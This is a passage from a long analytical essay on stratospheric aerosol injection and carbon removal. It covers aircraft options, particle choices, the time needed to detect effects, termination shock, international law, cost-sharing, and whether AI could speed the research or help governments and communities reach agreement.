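A newer design, the uncrewed IR-1, is smaller and uses an engine already on sale, whereas the engine best suited to SAIL powers the B-2 bomber and the military probably wouldn't sell it. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* reports that the engineer John Langford expects to build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million. Another three years and $1 billion would make the design ready for mass production. Delivering a million tonnes would take 267 aircraft, each flying twice a day on 250 days a year. Reflective assumes eight flights a day on 350 days, which reduces the fleet to about 50. A new aircraft is unlikely to manage that schedule at first, though robots that reload and inspect the planes would help.

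Aircraft that airlines already own could release gas into the stratosphere if they flew nearer the poles, though less efficiently. The stratosphere begins at about 18 kilometers near the equator but below 10 kilometers near the poles (Duffey, *SAI*), and a Boeing 777 can fly at 13 kilometers. Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025) ran 41 short simulations with different release heights, latitudes and seasons. They found that gas released at 13 kilometers and 60° north and south, in spring and summer, had 35 percent of the effect on sunlight that the same mass would have at 20 kilometers and 30°. The effect is smaller mainly because the droplets fall out after two or three months instead of more than eight.

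Duffey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The global climate response to High-Latitude Low-Altitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (HiLLA-SAI)*, repeated the test in three climate models. Releasing 12 million tonnes a year at 13 kilometers cooled the planet by 0.58 to 0.70 °C, which is 40 to 53 percent of the cooling from releasing the same amount at 21 kilometers near the tropics. The result is better for temperature than for sunlight because the Arctic responds strongly, partly by keeping more of its reflective sea ice. The Arctic cooled 2.4 to 3.8 times as much as the whole planet, while the tropics got less of the cooling. At 15 kilometers, global cooling rose to between 0.92 and 1.04 °C, so it would be well worth finding out how much higher a modified airliner can fly.

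If each jet carried 100 tonnes and made three flights a day for eight months, moving between hemispheres with the seasons, about 170 aircraft could deliver 12 million tonnes. Airlines already fly several hundred freighters of that size.

| | SAIL | IR-1 | Existing large jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 20 km | 18 km | 13 km |
| Load per flight | 25 tonnes of sulfur | 7.5 tonnes | about 100 tonnes |
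| Development | 7 years, $2.35 billion | 6 years, $1.1 billion | modifications only |
| Sulfur dioxide a year for 0.1 °C | 1 million tonnes | about 1 million tonnes | about 2 million tonnes |
| Aircraft for 0.1 °C | 34 | 50 to 267 | about 28 |

Estimates of the total time differ widely, partly because they measure to different endpoints. Smith (2024), in *An assessment of the infrastructural and temporal barriers constraining a near-term implementation*, advises modelers to allow about two decades between a funded decision and the target cooling. Reflective thinks a new aircraft would take well under ten years, because flying only in non-commercial airspace would avoid most of the certification process. David Keith, who leads research on the subject at the University of Chicago, told a conference in 2026 that a modest program could start in a couple of years, but more cooling could take a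 couple of decades.

### Solid particles

Sulfate warms the stratosphere and damages the ozone layer, so researchers are looking for solid particles that reflect sunlight with fewer side effects. *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement* lists calcite, titanium dioxide, alumina and synthetic diamond, among others. Calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, is non-toxic and might counteract ozone loss, but scientists know little about its chemistry in the stratosphere.

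In 2025 a Columbia University team led by Miranda Hack studied whether anyone could supply and spread such particles. According to State of the Planet, the team found that there was too little diamond available, and expected large orders for cubic zirconia or rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, to strain supply and push up prices. Calcium carbonate and alumina are plentiful enough. The more serious problem is that particles this small stick together, and the clumps reflect less sunlight than separate particles. Most climate models assume that every particle is the ideal size.

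AI could probably help a great deal here, since a laboratory can test within days whether a coating prevents clumping, and automated factories could make scarce materials. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) already proposes custom-made particles and sets a target of at most a few dollars per kilogram delivered. SAIL would deliver sulfur dioxide for about $1.40 per kilogram. But a new particle such as coated alumina would lack the evidence from a volcanic eruption that Pinatubo provides for sulfate.

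### What automated factories would shorten

In the research-only case, AI could finish the aircraft's design in weeks, but people would still have to build prototypes and test them in thin, cold air. Smith and Wagner think a military-style crash program could cut several years from their seven-year timeline, at much higher cost. Once a design works, a few hundred aircraft is a small order even for today's industry. Boeing can build more than one 737 a day, and at that pace a factory would complete 267 aircraft within nine months.

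Automated industry would also build the airfields, tanks and loading equipment, which take time even when the aircraft are ready. Developing the aircraft might then take one or two years, mostly for flight testing, and building the fleet perhaps another year. Automation would not speed up the climate's response. In the simulations by Duffey, Lee and colleagues, a constant release from the first year visibly affected global temperature within a few years and reached its full effect after about ten. Robots might therefore shorten Smith's two decades to about one, with most of the cooling in the first half of that decade.

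Going that fast could harm species, which survive a changing climate partly by moving. Those on land can typically spread by about 2 kilometers a year. *Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk in climate change* compares how fast species would have to move in several simulated futures. They had to move fastest when aerosol cooling started late and lowered the temperature rapidly. On land, they had to move even faster than they would with no aerosols. Under a gentle program that began early, the required speeds stayed within the natural variation of the past thousand years. If planners take this seriously, they will increase the releases gradually, and aircraft production will be much less of a bottleneck.

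### What small tests can show

Temple visited a laboratory at the University of Chicago where Mingyi Wang studies particles in a "miniature stratosphere", a glass tube chilled below −50 °C. Wang's team adds different gases and checks whether they form droplets of the right size or stick to existing ones. Jim Franke, who oversees the university's engineering work on aerosol cooling, told Temple he doubts that more simulations will settle what could go wrong.

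The next step would be to release gas from an aircraft. Reflective's *Supplementary methods* describes two experiments. In one, an aircraft releases about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide per flight, and a second aircraft follows the plume for several weeks to measure how droplets form and merge. This would provide information that global climate models can't, because a plume is too small for them to resolve. Reflective calculates that such a release would change the temperature by at most a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

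The larger experiment would release about 25,000 tonnes over a season and repeat this for several years. Satellites could follow the droplets for months and measure the sunlight they reflect. Reflective compares the experiment with the 2024 eruption of Ruang, in Indonesia, which released roughly 300,000 tonnes and had no measurable effect on the climate. At 0.1 °C per million tonnes, 25,000 tonnes would cool the planet by 0.0025 °C, while the global average temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year.

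These experiments could settle much of the chemistry, but they are far too small to show how the aerosols would affect the monsoon. An experiment large enough to show that would amount to deployment.

### Waiting for a signal

Even a real program would take years to prove itself. On Smith and Wagner's schedule, aerosols would slow warming by 0.02 °C a year. If natural causes such as El Niño make each year about 0.1 °C warmer or cooler than the trend, the uncertainty in a trend measured over *n* years is roughly:

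0.1 × √(12 ÷ *n*³) °C a year

| Years of measurements | Uncertainty in the trend | Effect ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 °C a year | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.011 °C a year | 1.8 |
| 15 | 0.006 °C a year | 3.4 |

Scientists usually want a ratio of at least 2, which takes nearly 11 years. In practice it would take longer, because warm years tend to cluster and nobody knows exactly how fast the planet would have warmed without the aerosols.

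Changes in rainfall are harder to detect. *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* estimates the effects of a program that holds warming at 1.5 °C, using a simple model built from 20 detailed simulations of aerosol cooling. It compares this scenario with a world that is equally warm but has less carbon dioxide. The difference in global rainfall exceeds natural variability after 11 years. In many regions, the differences in temperature and rainfall stay within natural variability through the end of the century.

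This is partly good news, since a side effect that takes decades to detect is small compared with ordinary variation. But if a country suffered a drought in the program's third year, neither the country nor the program's operators could show whether aerosols had caused it. Keys, Barnes and colleagues (2022) add in *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* that many regions could get warmer in the first decade even while the planet as a whole cooled.

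A larger release would have a detectable effect sooner. In simulations by Duffey, Lee and colleagues, releasing 12 million tonnes a year moved the global temperature outside its normal range within a few years. Scientists would therefore learn least from a gentle start, which is the safest option for ecosystems.

Better models could shorten the wait. If AI removed half of the natural variation from the record, for instance by predicting the effect of each El Niño, the 11 years would fall to about 7. It could also look for the whole geographical pattern of cooling instead of a single average. Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues have already used explainable AI, in which a neural network's answers can be traced to particular inputs, to distinguish the short-term effects of releases at different latitudes. AI could also run thousands of simulations to show how much rainfall in one region might vary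 by chance. Franke's doubts about simulations are less convincing for models also trained on the plume experiments. But because weather is chaotic, even a perfect model would predict a range of ways each region's weather could unfold over a decade, and observations would cover only the one that occurred.

Marine cloud brightening would be easier to test than stratospheric aerosols. Ships would spray fine droplets of seawater, which would dry into salt particles. Low clouds over the ocean would form more and smaller droplets around these particles, and so reflect more sunlight. Doubling the number of droplets in a cloud that reflects half the sunlight would make it reflect about 6 percentage points more, if the amount of water stayed the same. The salt falls out within days, so researchers could turn the sprayers on and off and compare treated clouds with nearby untreated ones hundreds of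 times a year. AI could learn much faster from such data than from a single decades-long aerosol program. The method is less certain to work at large scale, since some clouds thin out or evaporate when their droplets shrink. It also cools only certain patches of ocean, which can shift rainfall elsewhere, and thousands of ships would have to spray constantly.

### A different climate

Aerosols can return the average temperature to an earlier level without restoring the earlier climate. Sunlight drives evaporation more directly than the heat trapped by carbon dioxide does, so if aerosols canceled all the warming, global rainfall would fall below its original level. Canceling only part of the warming makes this shortfall smaller.

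The regional effects depend heavily on the latitude of the releases. State of the Planet reports that releases concentrated near the poles would probably disrupt tropical monsoons, while releases near the equator could affect the jet stream. Cooling only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt towards the other. Smith and Wagner therefore spread their releases over four latitudes, 15° and 30° on each side of the equator. AI could adjust the amounts every season as measurements came in, but it could not give every region the rainfall its people wanted, because a few release points can't control hundreds of local climates separately.

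Sulfate droplets damage ozone by providing surfaces on which chlorine from old refrigerants becomes reactive. That chlorine is slowly disappearing, so the damage per tonne should shrink over the coming decades. Duffey, Lee and colleagues expect releases near the poles to destroy more ozone in the lower stratosphere, because more of the sulfate stays at high latitudes.

The sulfur also comes down as acid. People already emit roughly 70 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year near the ground, so a program of 10 million tonnes would add about a seventh to that, spread over most of the planet. Using existing jets would take roughly two or three times as much sulfur for the same cooling. The oceans would keep acidifying as long as carbon dioxide kept rising.

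### A century of flights

Aerosols have to keep hiding the warming until carbon removal has undone it. Suppose that emissions reach net zero with 2 °C of warming and that aerosols hold the temperature at 1.5 °C. At 10 Gt of net removal a year, the aerosols are needed for:

0.5 °C ÷ 0.45 °C × 1,000 Gt ÷ 10 Gt a year ≈ 111 years

If 5 Gt a year of emissions remained, the same industry would need 222 years. With net removal of 40 Gt a year, it would take 28 years. Automated industry could therefore save far more time at the end of an aerosol program than at the beginning.

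Cooling would cost far less than removing the carbon dioxide. If sulfur dioxide releases started at 5 million tonnes a year and fell steadily to zero over the 111 years, they would total about 280 million tonnes and cost around $390 billion at Smith and Wagner's price. Removing 1,100 Gt of carbon dioxide at $150 a tonne would cost about $170 trillion, more than 400 times as much.

If aerosol cooling starts before net zero, the commitment grows with each year of emissions. A year of emissions at the present rate adds 0.019 °C of warming, and offsetting it raises the amount of sulfur dioxide needed annually by 0.19 million tonnes. In Smith and Wagner's plan, that means about six more aircraft for each year of emissions, and the larger fleet has to keep flying until someone removes the carbon dioxide.

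If the flights stopped suddenly, the droplets would be gone within a year or two and most of the hidden warming would return within about a decade, a rebound known as termination shock. With 0.5 °C of warming hidden, the planet would warm at roughly twice its recent pace of about 0.25 °C a decade. With 2 °C hidden, it would warm several times as fast, and much of the damage would come from the speed, because crops, forests and coral reefs would have little time to adjust.

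A short interruption would do little harm. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a program could avoid the shock by resuming within a few months, and that many countries could afford spare aircraft and bases. Winding the program down over several decades would also avoid the shock. A complete backup fleet of 95 SAIL aircraft, at about $100 million each, would cost less than $10 billion. Existing jets could fill in near the poles, though less efficiently. Automated factories that were still running could replace lost aircraft within months, but a war or an economic collapse serious enough to ground every aircraft might well stop the factories too.

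## Who must agree and who pays

Someone must also approve and pay for a few hundred aircraft or 20,000 capture plants. Governments would mostly argue about who may start aerosol cooling, because it is cheap but would change the weather in every country. Carbon removal disturbs few people outside the places that host it, but it is expensive and benefits the whole world, so the main dispute would be over who pays.

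### The law on reflecting sunlight

No treaty settles who may cool the planet by reflecting sunlight (solar geoengineering). The nearest thing to an international rule comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which almost every country except the United States has joined. In 2010 its members agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis, except for small studies in controlled settings. EnviroNews Nigeria calls this a de facto moratorium and notes that the members reaffirmed it in 2016. According to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, they reaffirmed it again in 2024 and invited countries to report what they had done about it. The members met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. The Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global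 action for nature* (2026) lists scientific subjects ranging from invasive species to synthetic biology, but not geoengineering.

These decisions are guidance and carry no penalties, so they would not stop a determined government. A 1977 treaty forbids hostile changes to the environment, but a country that cooled the planet would call its program peaceful.

Governments have not even agreed on how to study the technology. Switzerland proposed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024, but the assembly adopted neither, according to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), a collection on the geopolitics of climate intervention. In 2024 Switzerland asked for a group of experts to examine the technology, while several African and Pacific countries wanted a commitment not to use it.

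The main UN climate talks are also stuck. COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without adopting its main decision. The European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes a legal argument that an international group of scholars published around the same time. They hold that the duty of precaution in international law rules out developing solar geoengineering, testing it outdoors or deploying it. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows its risks are acceptable. The scholars argue that nobody can safely obtain that evidence for solar geoengineering, because any program large enough to provide it would impose the risks it was meant to measure. They criticize a May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme, which found the technology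 not currently viable but called further research prudent.

The scholars' argument holds for regional rainfall but is weaker for droplet chemistry, where small releases could resolve much of the uncertainty. It also applies precaution mainly to aerosol cooling, although a government that expects 2.8 °C of warming runs a serious risk whether or not it releases aerosols. Superhuman research would not end this dispute, because the scholars deny that the main problems are gaps in knowledge.

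Some American states have passed their own bans. In 2024 Tennessee outlawed releasing chemicals to change the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows up to five years in prison. Many supporters of these bills believe that ordinary aircraft already spray chemicals in secret. The bans could stop an experiment at a local airfield, but not droplets that drift in from elsewhere.

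### Experiments, companies and public opinion

The best-known experiment, SCoPEx, never took place. Researchers at Harvard planned to release up to about 2 kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they spread. They first wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing anything, but the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, objected, along with Swedish environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended holding off until the researchers had consulted the public, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

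Public money has since returned. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling, including research on governance, according to its *Who decides?* (2026). In *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor says funding for stratospheric research is rising massively. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) covers a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

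Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its investors earn a return only if some government buys, which gives the company a reason to promote deployment. A much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, released sulfur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government. Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

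Surveys suggest that the public is less hostile than these disputes imply. In 2024 Chad Baum and colleagues published a survey of 30,284 people in 30 countries, about a thousand in each. Support for climate intervention was higher in poorer countries, where people were younger and felt more threatened by warming. A 20-country study by Nadja Contzen and colleagues, published the same year, found reluctant acceptance of solar geoengineering as a last resort. It covered 2,248 members of the general public, only about 112 per country, so its figures for single countries are rough. Most people know almost nothing about the subject until they read about it in a survey, and their views could change quickly after a drought.

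### Why one country could act alone

Cooling the world by 1 °C would take 10 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. At Smith and Wagner's price, that would cost $14 billion a year, within the $10 to $20 billion range in ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*. If 1 °C of warming costs the world 2 percent of its annual output of about $120 trillion, the damage is $2.4 trillion a year. A country that suffers 1 percent of that damage loses $24 billion a year, so it could save money by paying for all the cooling itself, if the aerosols prevented most of the damage and caused little of their own. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone else.

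Few countries could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection against resistance. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a program that would need a hundred or more special aircraft to lower the temperature by 1 °C by 2050, which they regard as too fast to be sensible. Only ten countries have companies that could build the airframes or engines: the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Aerospace companies depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to build the fleet without at least tacit approval. The aircraft would also need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, and six of the ten already have access to these.

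Horton and his co-authors conclude that only the United States and China could continue geoengineering against strong opposition, because other countries could not withstand the pressure. No one knows whether either could stop the other. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate.

That conclusion depends on the scale and location chosen. About 28 existing large jets flying near the poles could cool the planet by 0.1 °C, and many more than ten countries could buy or lease that many. Automated industry could also increase the number of aircraft makers. Binder expects that a country with few people but many robots could outproduce a far more populous one, and that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. The first country to automate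 might therefore have no equal rival to restrain it.

Other governments could respond by imposing sanctions, denying the aircraft access to bases and airspace, or threatening to shoot them down. They could also warm the planet back up by releasing a powerful short-lived greenhouse gas, which Andy Parker, Joshua Horton and David Keith examined in 2018 under the name counter-geoengineering. Or they could join the program in return for a say in how much to cool.

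States might also want solar geoengineering for reasons unrelated to the climate. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous program could signal a country's power, which would make larger deployments more likely. Möller and Young call for more attention to such rivalry in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*. The Centre for Future Generations led two ARIA-funded studies of how governments might negotiate over deployment, and found that strategic competition and sovereignty tended to outweigh concern for the climate. Negotiators often overlooked the scientific experts, according to ARIA. If governments overlook human experts because other interests matter more to them, they have little reason to treat a better-informed AI differently.

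Compensation might make agreement easier. A country that demanded damages for a particular drought would probably lose its case, because the cause would be hard to prove. In 2019 Horton and Keith proposed insurance that pays whenever rainfall drops below a set level, whatever the cause. A rich automated economy could easily afford such payments, and AI could calculate fair thresholds for thousands of districts. The countries that pay would still have to keep paying for as long as the flights lasted.

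### The bill for removal

Carbon removal has the opposite of the free-driver problem. Economists call it a public good because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so each country would rather let the others do it. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about $190 of damage worldwide over its time in the air. A country that suffers 1 percent of that damage gains $1.90 by removing a tonne, far less than any plausible price of capturing it.

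Few buyers need carbon removal for anything besides repairing the climate. A factory needs electricity to run, but it doesn't need anyone to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Most purchases of newer kinds of removal therefore come from companies that buy voluntarily, chiefly Microsoft. The European Union has set up a certification scheme to encourage investment, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, but certificates are worth little without buyers. US tax law offers a credit of up to $180 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a company captures from the air and stores underground. Paying the full credit on 10 Gt a year would cost $1.8 trillion, about a third of federal revenue.

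For the world as a whole, the cost is large but affordable:

| Price per tonne | Yearly cost of 10 Gt | Share of world output now | After two doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 trillion | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $300 | $3 trillion | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| $1,000 (about today's price) | $10 trillion | 8.3% | 2.1% |

At $300 a tonne, removal would cost about as much as the world spends on its armed forces. The last column keeps the price constant while output grows from $120 trillion to $480 trillion. High interest rates could raise the price when growth is fastest, and cheap robots could lower it.

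A tax on emissions could raise the money at first. Removal at $100 a tonne would require a tax of only $24 a tonne on today's emissions of 42 Gt a year. But the tax would have to rise to $200 a tonne once emissions had fallen to 5 Gt a year, and it would raise nothing at zero emissions. Most of the cooling comes from removal after that point, so governments would have to pay for it from general taxes or from funds they had built up earlier.

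Governments would then have to divide the bill. The table shows how $1 trillion a year would be split under three possible rules, using rounded figures for fossil emissions and for output at market prices.

| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all past emissions | $240 billion | $150 billion | $35 billion |
| Share of present emissions | $130 billion | $320 billion | $80 billion |
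| Share of world output | $260 billion | $170 billion | $35 billion |

The United States would pay about half as much under the second rule as under the other two, while China and India would pay roughly twice as much. Each country could reasonably argue for the rule that suits it. Growth would quickly change the third row, because the countries that automated first would soon produce most of the world's output.

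### A reason to wait

Carbon removal also competes for investment with building more robots, which earns very high returns in a fast-growing economy. If a fund earns 30 percent a year, $1 trillion set aside now becomes about $8 trillion after eight years. At a constant price of $100 a tonne, that could pay to remove about 80 Gt instead of 10 Gt.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the damage in the meantime. The EPA's figure of $190 uses a discount rate of about 2 percent. Treated as a constant yearly cost, it comes to:

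$190 × 0.02 ≈ $3.80 per tonne per year

Waiting a year saves the interest on the price of removal but allows another year of damage. Removing a tonne now is therefore the better choice only if it costs less than:

yearly damage ÷ interest rate

Damage would probably grow with the economy, because there would be more for heat and floods to destroy. If the two grow in proportion, the highest price worth paying is:

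| Interest rate | Today's output | 4 times today's | 16 times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $190 | $760 | $3,040 |
| 7% | $54 | $217 | $870 |
| 30% | $13 | $51 | $203 |

At 30 percent interest, carbon removal at $150 a tonne would not be worth buying until the economy had grown about twelvefold. That would take around seven years if output doubled every two years. If the price of removal were also falling, the best time to buy would be even later.

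William Nordhaus's early climate models recommended modest action because, as Noah Gordon recounts in Jacobin, they discounted the future heavily on the grounds that richer descendants could afford the climate costs. Explosive growth would make this argument far stronger than it was under Nordhaus's assumptions.

The calculation that favors waiting is questionable, partly because the people harmed by the delay may not be the ones who get rich. A farmer in Bangladesh who loses a field to the sea in 2031 gains nothing from a robot factory in Texas unless its owners share the income. The calculation also treats all damage as money that later growth can replace, but growth can't replace a species or an ice sheet. And if the growth raises emissions, waiting increases the amount of repair needed.

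Waiting also makes sense only if someone eventually pays for removal, and in 2035 each government would have the same reason to leave it to others as it has now. A law that put money into a protected fund every year would make the promise to pay later more believable, though a later parliament could still spend the money on something else. The argument for waiting is much weaker in the research-only case, because returns of 30 percent require robots that build robots. Even then, someone would have to buy some removal early to bring its price down.

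### Gordon's case that politics is too slow

Gordon argues that technological progress may not change political relations quickly enough to avert catastrophe. He accepts that AI might produce astonishing inventions well before the middle of the century, and compares people trying to imagine what a superintelligent machine could do with a dog trying to understand antibiotics.

Gordon argues that promises of a future solution give governments and companies an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels now. The promised cleanup then relies on carbon removal, which is unprofitable. Competition also keeps AI companies from acting for the common good, because even a well-meaning firm may fear that rivals will overtake it if it slows down. Gordon therefore thinks AI could help fix the climate only under public control.

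Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, argues in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* that climate change is a problem of willpower, not information. He imagines people in 2035 who, after investing $15 trillion, ask a superintelligence how to decarbonize. It answers with their own research from the 2020s. Friedman recommends a carbon tax and a modern power grid.

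A government needs much less willpower to close a coal plant when the replacement costs half as much, but Friedman treats willpower as if it did not depend on price. The ozone layer is the best example of technology making political agreement easier. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which took effect in 1989. Chemical companies could see how to make substitutes for the gases that destroyed ozone, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Carbon removal lacks the advantage of substitutes, because it adds a cost instead of replacing a product that people already buy.

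Public control, Gordon's remedy, would not be enough either, though his diagnosis is more convincing. Government-owned companies mine most of India's coal and run much of China's coal power. A state that controlled a superhuman AI would still gain only its own share of the benefit from each tonne of carbon dioxide it removed, so it would have the same reason as a private company to leave the work to others.

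### Binder's case that someone will say yes

Binder starts from the same competition and expects it to speed up automation. He agrees that regulation will slow automated industry, but thinks that stopping automation would be very hard, because robots could build an automated economy almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If the United States refused to automate, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both refused, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Countries would also always be tempted to automate, because any that did would be far richer within a few years.

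This reasoning works for factories because the country that permits them keeps most of the gain. But when a country permits and pays for a capture plant, nearly all the benefit goes abroad. Competition could even discourage removal, because a government that worries about its rival's army would care if its economy grew more slowly. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. If one of two such rivals shifted 2.5 percent of its output from investment to removal, and its growth slowed in proportion, after ten years it would be 52 times its original size and its rival would be 64 times.

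But Binder's argument applies very well if somebody else pays. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so removing a tonne in Oman helps as much as removing one in Ohio. Countries with suitable rock and empty land could compete to host the plants, and a refusal in one place would matter little. This would avoid many disputes over permits and pipelines. It could also reward the host with the loosest rules, so buyers would have to check the wells for leaks.

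One willing government is enough to start cooling the planet with aerosols, and the resulting changes in rainfall would also affect countries that refused to agree.

If the United States, China and the European Union agreed to pay for removal and put a tariff on goods from countries that did not, staying out of the coalition would become expensive. They might agree to this more readily once output had doubled twice. But the tariff would have to cost a country more than contributing would, and an economy that made nearly everything it needed with its own robots would depend less on trade.

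Binder also gives a reason to fear that politics would get worse. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Robots could supply both the income and the army. He warns that full automation could make every state resemble one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. Voters who wanted cleaner air or a lower temperature would then have less power to demand it, at a time when their country could most easily pay for it.

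### Whether AI could help people agree

The best evidence that AI can help people agree comes from small groups. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members criticized the group's favorite, and the system revised it. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussion.

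That is a modest advantage, and the participants had little to lose, since they did not have to give up land or pay a share of $1 trillion. A town deciding whether to accept carbon storage might still benefit, because a system like this could collect thousands of residents' objections and find changes that would satisfy most of them. Talks between governments are harder to help this way, since diplomats often understand each other's positions well and disagree because their interests conflict.

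AI could also help in such talks by drafting a treaty overnight in every language, testing how each cost-sharing formula would affect each country, and searching satellite images for secret releases. It could show negotiators how different release plans would probably change their countries' rainfall, though Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* warns that relying too heavily on models can create false confidence. Cheaper verification might matter most, since governments accept limits more readily when they can see whether others obey them.

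AI can also change people's minds directly. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Such conversations might weaken support for the American state bans that are based on a false belief about aircraft trails. A larger 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

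Persuading people is different from obtaining their consent, which requires that they can refuse and that their refusal counts. If a company's AI could talk almost anyone into accepting a storage well, their agreement would be weak evidence that the well was good for them. A government could reduce this danger by giving residents an AI adviser that worked for them and had no stake in the project.

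Consent also has to come from whoever has the authority to give it. Even if a million Kenyans wanted cooler summers, that would not commit their government to a century-long program, and Kenya's agreement would not bind Ethiopia. The Saami Council objected to the first SCoPEx flight mainly because of where the research might lead and because nobody had asked the people who lived there. An AI could have explained to the council in minutes that the flight would release nothing, but that would not have addressed either objection.
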